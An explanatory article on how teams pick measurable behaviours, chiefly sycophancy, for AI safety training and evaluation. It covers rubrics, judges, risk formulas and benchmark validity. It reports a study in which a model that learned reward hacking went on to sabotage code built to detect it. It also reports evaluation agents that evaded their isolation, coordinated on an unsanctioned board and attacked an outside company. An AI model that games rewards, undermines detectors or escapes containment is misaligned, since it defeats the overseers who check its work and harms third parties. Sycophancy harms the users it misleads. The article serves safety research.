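# Criteria for choosing measurable model behaviours as targets for safety training and evaluation

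## What does it mean to choose a behaviour as a safety target?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and then go through further training that shapes how they respond to people. Safety training is the part of this later training that aims to make harmful behaviour rarer. In a safety evaluation, a team puts a model in a set of situations and records what it does. Neither can cover everything a model might do wrong, because people use these models for almost anything and every test takes staff time and computing power. Teams therefore choose particular behaviours to target, such as flattering users, inventing facts or helping with dangerous requests.

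A team can miss a failure it did not choose to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed this risk for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests tracked it. Results from the existing tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it within days.

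### Behaviour, propensity and capability

A behaviour is something a model observably does in a defined kind of situation. Agreeing with a user's false claim is a behaviour, whereas "wanting to be liked" is a guess about its cause. A propensity is how often a model shows a behaviour when it could act otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes propensities, which are what a system tends to do, from capabilities, which are what it can do. Regulators also make this distinction. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP of the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose models, lists a model's capabilities and propensities as separate sources of large-scale risk.

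The words "when it could act otherwise" exclude mistakes that a model makes out of ignorance. Suppose a user gives the wrong date for a battle and the model agrees. The model may not know the right date. But if it gives the right date in answer to a neutral question and drops it once the user objects, it has shown sycophancy, the field's name for excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. A test that mixes the two cases will record a fall in sycophancy whenever a new model simply knows more history.

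Propensities also differ from capabilities in that a model can have too much or too little of one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a model with moderate caution picks the best option. They write the probability of success on such a task as

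P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The parameter a sets how steeply success falls at those limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Both σ terms are close to 1 well inside a wide range, and one of them drops towards 0 beyond either limit. If b₂ goes to infinity, the last term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the standard model of a capability, in which more is always better.

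Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users, but a model can also agree too little. A model that contradicted every user would never flatter anyone, but it would be useless as an adviser. Training should therefore reduce only excessive agreement, and somebody has to decide how much is excessive.

### From a worry to a target

No one can yet train against or test for a worry as general as "the model flatters people". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends working from a broad safety concern to a specific outcome, then to a factor that evaluators can measure. For flattery in advice conversations, the concern might be damage to people's relationships. One outcome would be a user who becomes less sympathetic to a partner after the model only agrees with the user. A measurable factor is how often the model endorses one person's account of a quarrel without hearing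 the other's. That frequency is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that evaluators cannot measure directly.

The worry becomes a target behaviour, one that a team sets out to reduce, increase or track, once it has a definition, a set of scenarios, a judge and a score. A scenario is one situation in which the behaviour could appear, and a trial is one run of the model on one scenario. The judge is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether the behaviour appeared. The safe score is then

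safe score = trials in which the model behaves as wanted ÷ all trials,

and the failure rate is one minus the safe score.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) supplies all four for its Claude models. It defines sycophancy as excessive agreement with a person's perspective when the model should challenge it, for example declaring a partner to be "definitely gaslighting" the user on the user's word alone. The scenarios were roughly 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The judge was an AI classifier that assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, a safe score of 0.91. The score was 0.75 for conversations about relationships and 0.62 for those about spirituality.

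Anthropic chose relationship advice for training because it produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, although spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy. Relationship questions made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and a quarter of those were sycophantic. That is 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the sycophantic ones.

A single failure rate depends on the mix of scenarios, a weakness that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find in most propensity measurements. In the same figures, the failure rate outside relationship questions works out at roughly 7%. If relationship questions doubled to 24% of the total and Claude behaved exactly as before, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

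The same worry could lead another team to a different target. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier tests relied on claims with a checkable answer, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France, which requests for advice seldom contain. They defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their scenarios were 3,027 open-ended advice questions and 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment blamed the writer in half of the posts, and the eight models tested sided with the writer in 42% of those on average. Gemini-1.5-Flash ranked as the least sycophantic model, whereas an earlier study by other researchers had ranked it the most.

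*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures sycophancy by having people rate conversations with a questionnaire. Its three components are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters associated obsequiousness with a bad impression of the chatbot and excitement with a good one, so a team that adopts the scale has to decide whether to train away something users enjoy. None of these definitions is the single correct one, so a claim that a model has become "less sycophantic" means little until the reader knows which definition was used.

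### Situations, judges and comparisons

Behaviour evaluations are harder to build than capability tests, which usually have a correct answer. The test situations have to resemble those a model will meet in use. Evaluators can copy real use closely, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it ran models in a real coding tool on a real codebase to test whether they would sabotage safety research. Evaluators can also vary the conditions to find out which ones cause the behaviour. Anthropic did some of this when it found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. These conversations may differ in other ways too, so a controlled test would take one conversation and add or remove only the objection.

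The judge needs a rubric, a written description of what counts as the behaviour. Rubrics written without reference to real model output tend to miss borderline cases, so it helps to draft them alongside examples. Cheng and colleagues wrote their instructions for an AI judge this way, starting from a definition in the literature and adding examples where the judge needed them. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) presents Docent, a program from the research organisation Transluce that turns vague descriptions of behaviour into concrete rubrics. A rubric can go out of date when new models misbehave in ways its writers had not seen.

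Comparing models with each other or over time requires the same scenarios and the same judge for each model. Judges and scenarios need updating as models change, but a team that changes one element at a time can still tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the test. Anthropic stress-tested its newer models on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the conversation so far, presented the earlier model's replies as the new model's own, and graded what it wrote next. On this test, Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. These rates can't be compared with the 25% from ordinary conversations, because the stress test contains only hard cases. Some of the improvement may also come from how the conversations were chosen, since selecting those where older models failed is likely to favour any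 model that fails in different places.

### Training, testing and monitoring

A team can train on a target behaviour, test for it before release, or monitor it once people are using the model. OpenAI did all three with sycophancy, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In training, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to improve. Before release, it ran the models on a fixed set of messages, and the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real users, it measured a random sample of responses and found sycophancy 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. These drops are similar to the 64% drop on the fixed test, which is encouraging, though OpenAI called the real-user figures preliminary.

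Many behaviours suit only one or two of these uses. Training requires a judge that can practically score a great many responses, and responses that differ from one another. In Anthropic's method, Claude wrote two answers to each invented relationship scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them. If both answers are equally good or bad, the model learns little from the comparison. A flaw in the judge also does more damage in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for exploiting it.

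A test before release can use slower judges, including human experts, but someone must decide what to do about a bad result. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mostly to track progress, and seldom to block a launch. It has since committed to treating such behaviours as grounds for holding a model back, even when it has only proxy measurements or testers' impressions.

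Monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but only after users have encountered them, and it works badly for rare events. OpenAI describes emotional dependency on the chatbot as highly important but apparently rare. If one conversation in 10,000 showed it, a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain no cases. Purpose-built scenarios avoid this problem, and a few months later OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance with AI graders.

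### The conditions for a good target

Research teams often choose target behaviours using four conditions: a harm link, reliability, headroom and changeability. These conditions are drawn from research practice, not from a single published standard. Individual teams tend to state only some of them. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports choosing ten failures because they were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model.

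The harm link is the evidence that a behaviour causes or contributes to a specified harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to repair their relationship with the other person. They also trusted the AI more, which is a reason not to treat user satisfaction as a measure of safety. The studies measured intentions, so they do not show whether people go on to lose friends or partners, and chat transcripts cannot show this either.

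Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under equivalent conditions. Without it, a team cannot tell an improvement from luck. OpenAI, for example, attributed a small drop in one of GPT-5's safety scores to natural noise in the test. Judges also add noise. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the AI judge matched the majority of three human annotators in at least 83% of cases on every measure. A judge that sometimes disagrees with people can still rank models correctly if its errors affect all of them equally.

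Headroom is the distance between a model's present safe score and the best attainable one. If a perfect score is attainable, Claude's headroom was 0.25 in relationship advice and 0.09 in personal guidance as a whole. A perfect score often isn't attainable, or even desirable. Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing of a problem in 90% of answers, but human advisers also did so in 60%, and many of those human answers were presumably sensible. OpenAI reported that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, and built a harder set because the old one could no longer be used to measure small changes. Such a test may still be worth running to detect whether a later model does worse.

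Changeability is how much an intervention can change the behaviour itself, not just its score. The results for sycophancy are mixed. Anthropic saw large reductions after its new training but doesn't claim that the training caused them, because much else had changed between the two models and it had no version trained without the new data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three families of open models through the stages of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, all three were less likely than the base model to give up a correct answer under pressure from a user. But the same stage generally brought the largest single increase on measures of social sycophancy. A team that ran only one of these tests could report the same training as a success or a failure, depending on which one it chose.

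## How can a behaviour be shown to cause harm?

If sycophancy causes harm, some people end up worse off than they would have been if the model had answered differently. Researchers can't observe both versions of the same conversation, so they rely on incident records, experiments on people, experiments on models, and reasoning about how the harm could occur. Each kind of evidence can prove something different, and for most behaviours a team will have only one or two kinds.

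### Incident records

Incident records can show that a behaviour has reached the public and that a harm is possible. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that an ordinary change in training can make a model much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI's account contains no count of users who acted on bad advice and no comparison with users of the earlier version.

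The most serious cases come from news reports and lawsuits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites reports that connect sycophantic chatbots with delusions, self-harm and suicide. These reports justify investigation, but a person may turn to a chatbot because of a crisis that had already begun, and might have come to harm anyway. Reporters also seldom write about similar conversations that ended without incident, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm from news stories.

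### Experiments on users

An experiment can address the first of these problems by randomly assigning people to a model that shows the behaviour or one that doesn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026, reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In all three, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

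The table gives the difference that the sycophantic version made, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, human-like or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

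The live chat is the most realistic of the three and produced the smallest effects. Its 95% confidence interval for willingness to repair runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed the effect on people's judgements, which suggests that a notice saying "this is an AI" would not protect them. In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received the non-sycophantic version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. These messages are closer to real conduct than ratings on a scale.

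These experiments had no neutral group, so a gap between the two groups could arise because flattery made people more sure of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. The researchers left out a neutral reply because participants often read one as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The *Science* experiments measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. Still, the null result makes it more likely that some of the larger effects in those experiments came from the criticism in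 the comparison group.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day or, in a control group, used no AI. By the end, people assigned the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. The two groups did not differ measurably in time spent with others. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

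The most direct challenge to the claim that sycophancy causes harm comes from an economics study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision with no AI, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who started on opposite sides should end up further apart.

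They ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. It seems to have supplied enough useful information to outweigh this, since accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks that had a right answer. When the researchers raised the bias from 29 to 59 points, people's choices converged less, but they were still not significantly further apart than those of people who had used no AI.

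Whether this counts against sycophancy as a target depends on the comparison. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are good for people should compare using a chatbot with not using one, and on these tasks the chatbot did well. A safety team needs to compare a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, because its training can make advice less sycophantic but will not stop people from asking for it. On that comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings. Their tasks did not include quarrels with a partner or friend, where a model often gets only one side's account and has few facts to add.

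Harm is easier to establish when a question has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy, and researchers tested their beliefs about the subject before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot changed more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The harm here is a mistake the user keeps, which an experimenter can count within the session.

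However, ethics limits what experiments on users can test. The *Science* experiments used fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants, and no ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can drive people to self-harm. Experiments therefore measure mild, common outcomes, while severe ones appear only in incident records.

### Experiments in which one behaviour leads to worse ones

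Some behaviours matter more for what a model learns along with them than for the damage they do directly. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. For instance, a coding model might make a program exit early and report success so that the tests never run. The direct damage is a program that doesn't work.

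Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in tests that did not reward cheating. The researchers started with a model that had not yet gone through safety training and taught it about ways to cheat. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because the cheats worked on them. In the tests, the model cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In 12% of trials of one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

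Because this was an experiment on a model, the researchers could change the suspected cause and see whether the effect went away. Preventing the reward hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. When the training prompts instead presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still did it, but much less of the wider misbehaviour followed. The harm therefore depends on how the model learned to reward hack as well as on how often it does so. A team that tracks only the rate of reward hacking could miss a rise or fall in the danger, so it should also test for the wider misbehaviour.

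The experiment shows that this spread can happen, but it does not show how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose the tasks. It also measured only misbehaviour in tests, not whether such misbehaviour harms anyone.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation caused damage to an outside party when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's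 scorer worked rather than to steal the answer keys.

If METR is right, the incident links a serious harm outside the laboratory to an interest in the scoring process, which is also central to reward hacking. It does not show that reward hacking during training caused the attack, since nobody has run the same evaluation with otherwise identical agents that never learned to cheat. The incident still matters for how a team should define its target, because a test that looked only for stolen answers would have missed most of what METR thinks the agents were seeking.

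### Reasoning from a threat model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. It may be the only evidence available for a harm that has never happened or that researchers cannot ethically produce. The account is easier to check when researchers state every assumption, as they must to build a simulation.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot with a set rate of sycophancy and a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this user can become confident in something false, because the chatbot's replies depend on what the user already believes. In further simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to allow for it became confident in false beliefs much less often at every rate of sycophancy. They were still generally worse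 off with a chatbot that invented facts to please them than with one that invented facts regardless of their views.

Given its assumptions about the chatbot, the simulation proves that sycophancy can mislead a user who reasons without error. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, because none took part. It suggests an experiment in which researchers tell one group of users about sycophancy, tell another group nothing, and compare what the two groups come to believe.

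A threat model can also be persuasive and wrong. Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers from the social and computer sciences to predict them. Of these, 82% expected the chatbot to push people's choices further apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. The experts' reasoning was sensible, and the experiment partly supported it, since added sycophancy pushed in the direction they expected. But they seem to have underestimated the information in the advice, which had the opposite effect. A team that relies on a threat model alone should at least list the ways the same behaviour, or the help that comes with it, could reduce the harm.

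### Calculating the risk

Once a team has some evidence for a harm link, it can estimate how much harm the behaviour does:

risk = relevant conversations × failure rate × probability of harm given failure × severity.

Suppose that people hold 1,000,000 conversations a day with a model, and that 2% of them are relevant, meaning that the behaviour could appear in them. That makes 20,000 relevant conversations. If the model fails in 30% of those, it fails 6,000 times a day. If 0.1% of failures lead to harm, the result is

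1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 6 harms a day.

Multiplying this number of harms by their severity gives the total amount of harm. Training that halved the failure rate to 15% would prevent three harms a day if the failures it removed were as dangerous as those that remained.

A developer can count conversations, use a classifier to estimate what share are relevant, and measure the failure rate with an evaluation. The developer usually doesn't know how likely a failure is to cause harm, because it sees the conversation but not what the user does afterwards. In the example, a probability of 0.01% would mean 0.6 harms a day, and a probability of 1% would mean 60. This uncertainty matters far more than whether the failure rate is 30% or 28%, although teams spend most of their effort measuring the failure rate.

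Experiments of the usual size cannot measure the probability of harm when the harm is rare. In a study of 800 people split into two equal groups, 400 would use a sycophantic model. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of being harmed, the expected number harmed would be 0.4, so the study would most likely record none. Researchers therefore measure a more common effect, such as a lower willingness to apologise. To estimate the number of damaged relationships from that effect, they would have to know how often an apology saves a relationship.

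The probability of harm also has to be the extra probability that the failure adds. Some people who ask for advice about a relationship will lose it whatever the model tells them. Write p₁ for the probability of harm after a failure and p₀ for the probability of harm had the model behaved well in the same conversation. The harm due to the behaviour is then

failures × (p₁ − p₀).

If p₁ is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.04%, the 6,000 failures cause 3.6 harms a day, not 6. Incident records can at best help estimate p₁. Estimating p₀ requires a comparison group, and the result can depend on whether that group uses a critical AI, a neutral AI or no AI, as the experiments on sycophancy show.

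For some behaviours the missing factor is much easier to estimate, because the failure is very nearly the harm itself. Suppose that an AI agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks a day on people's computers and that 1% of these involve deleting files. In 0.1% of those tasks it deletes something the user wanted to keep, and half of those users have no backup. The agent then causes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 harms a day. This is almost as many as in the sycophancy example, even though the failure rate is 300 times lower, so ranking behaviours by failure rate alone would put this one far too low.

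The formula treats its factors as separate, but they can affect one another. In the *Science* experiments, people were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so sycophancy may increase the number of relevant conversations. By contrast, users enjoyed Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic chatbot less and found it less useful, perhaps because it was more sycophantic than people like. Harm may also build up over many conversations with the same person, as seems to have happened in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A probability per conversation measures such harm poorly, so a team would do better to count users and weeks of use.

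Severity is also hard to compare across different kinds of harm. A team can measure a lost file in hours of work, but no agreed unit covers both lost files and lost friendships. Reporting the number of harms and describing the severity of each is usually more honest than combining them in a single score.

### Screening candidate behaviours for harm

A team with hundreds of candidate behaviours or scenarios can't run an experiment on each. It can instead ask raters to judge how harmful they are and drop those that aren't judged harmful. The results depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked.

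*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to screen harms that an agent might cause while using a computer to carry out an ordinary request. In one example, a user asks for a restricted account and the agent weakens the login security of the whole system. Three language models scored each candidate harm from 0 to 100 on the following criteria.

| Criterion | What the judges assessed | Minimum score |
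|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether the agent could do it with the files, programs and permissions available | 80 |
| Plausibility | Whether it could result from a realistic misreading of the task | 70 |
| Severity | How badly it would damage the user, their data or the system | 65 |

On the severity scale, a score of 50 meant a mild, reversible disruption, such as closing an unimportant program, and 100 meant serious damage, such as leaking private data. The researchers combined the three judges' verdicts by majority vote. After a parallel check on the wording of the requests, they had 361 test cases drawn from 66 ordinary tasks.

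Feasibility and plausibility concern whether the harm could happen, and severity is the last factor in the risk formula. But the scores are not estimates of those factors. A plausibility score of 70, for example, does not mean that the agent will behave that way 70% of the time. In the later results, the researchers produced harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of test cases on operating-system tasks, but their automatic evaluator rated the harm as high or critical in only about 10%. They had also reworded the requests up to ten times to find a failure, and for this model they counted only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording. The 72.5% is therefore evidence that failures are possible across many tasks, but it should not be used as a failure rate in the risk formula.

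Researchers can ask human raters whether they see the harm that a test is meant to contain. For *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) built scenarios in which a model acting as a manager has to choose between an option that meets a goal but causes people some harm and one that protects them but does less for the goal. They asked 25 annotators which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 meant that the option intended as harmful was much worse and 4 meant that neither was worse. The average was 2.9. In control scenarios, where only objects such as furniture could be damaged, the average was 4.0.

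These ratings confirm that people see the intended difference, but they do not measure severity. An option that causes a bruise and one that causes a death could both score 1 if the alternative harmed nobody. The average of 2.9 is also close to neutral, and it varied by up to two points between categories. Simhi and colleagues therefore excluded whole subject areas and types of harm that averaged above 3.0 and ran their main tests on the rest. This was a reasonable use of a small group of annotators, although a mild scenario in a generally harmful category would still have been included.

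The strictest of these checks is in *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), a platform for testing models that interpret physical scenes, such as a road or a robot's workspace. Each test has a correct answer and a target, the specific wrong answer that an attacker tries to make the model give. Because a wrong answer is not necessarily dangerous, annotators judged, for all 174 cases about driving and robotic manipulation, whether acting on each answer would be unsafe. They saw the two answers in random order and did not know which was the target, so they could not simply mark every target as unsafe.

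Annotators judged 50.6% of the targets unsafe, against 5.7% of the correct answers. The second figure provides a baseline for how often annotators call an answer unsafe even when it is right. The targets are clearly more dangerous than the correct answers, but about half would apparently do no harm. The share of targets judged unsafe was 73.8% for driving and 36.7% for manipulation. The platform's main score counts every wrong answer that an attack produces, whether or not it is dangerous. A team that wanted to use these cases to reduce harm could keep the 88 targets judged unsafe and report the other 86 separately, as a measure of accuracy under attack. It would still have to find out whether a better score on those 88 goes with fewer accidents in use.

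## Does the test score stand for the behaviour and the harm?

Before release, a team can't directly observe how a model will behave in real conversations or how much harm will follow, so it relies on test scores as a stand-in for both. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A sycophancy test lacks construct validity if models score well because they know more history or have recognised the test, rather than because they flatter people less.

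*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a fixed scoring method. It found that 81% cover only risks the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate, which counts a mild insult and a credible threat as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

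### When a lower score does not mean less harm

Yu and colleagues argue that halving a toxicity score, which rates how abusive a model's output is, does not necessarily halve the harm. Researchers have usually not checked how a given difference in score affects the people who read the output. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, of which 90 score 0.4 and ten score 0.9. The average is 0.45. If training lowers the 90 milder replies to 0.15 and leaves the other ten unchanged, the average falls by half, to 0.225. But if the ten worst replies cause most of the harm, the total harm has hardly changed.

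As in the risk formula, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% sexual content. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1 in 90,000 of all conversation requests for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The review gives a lower figure for sexual content that does not follow from its formula.) The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. These estimates don't measure the harm per reply, and a single reply about self-harm may do far more damage than one with sexual content.

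Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as a stroke. An intervention that changes the surrogate must also change the outcome, and a correlation between the two isn't enough to show that it will. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in a large trial more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

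A safety score can stand for a harm only if training that changes the score also changes the harm. A direct test would give some users the model from before the training and others the model from after it, then compare the two groups' outcomes. The experiments on sycophantic advice compared more and less sycophantic replies, so they support the link from the behaviour to the outcome, but they do not show that a fall in a particular test score reflects less sycophancy. The condition also has to hold for each training method separately, because training can break a link between score and harm that held before.

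### Four checks on a score

Most teams cannot run such a trial, but they can check whether the score at least reflects the behaviour.

| Check | What a valid score should do | A result that would fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Rank models much as other tests of the same behaviour do | The rankings are unrelated or reversed |
| Independence | Vary separately from things the test should not measure, such as general ability | General ability largely determines the score |
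| Separation | Differ between models known to differ in the behaviour | The models score the same, or in the wrong order |
| Prediction | Forecast how often the behaviour occurs in real use | Real rates are far from the forecast, or move the other way |

Social scientists use "convergent validity" for agreement between measures of the same trait and "discriminant validity" for independence between measures of different traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

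### Agreement with other tests

Researchers usually compare tests by how they rank the same models. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed with one another. Benchmarks within the refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection groups often did not, and some correlations within these groups were close to zero or negative.

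Low agreement between two tests does not show that either is wrong, because they may measure different parts of a broad concept. This is probably true of the two sycophancy tests that ranked Gemini-1.5-Flash so differently.

High agreement between two tests can also be misleading. Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, some of which used AI judges. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of how closely they agreed than whether they measured the same concept. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the second test uses different scenarios and a different kind of judge.

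Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one benchmark could stand in for another when a developer chooses a model for an AI agent. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe conduct in records of agents' work, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The disagreement does not discredit either benchmark, because they target different behaviours, but neither can serve as a general score for agent safety.

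AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a test of something close to AgentHarm's own target. Wang and colleagues gave the models forbidden requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.72 across 19 models, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Such correlations are unreliable when they are based on few models. Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

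### Independence from general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this check well known in AI safety with *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

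| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

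The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability about as strongly as an ordinary capability test would. A developer could have raised either score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

The correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues counted this as a low correlation because nobody could use the test to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. But the score still partly reflects capability. The result also describes models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models such as GPT-5 specifically against sycophancy.

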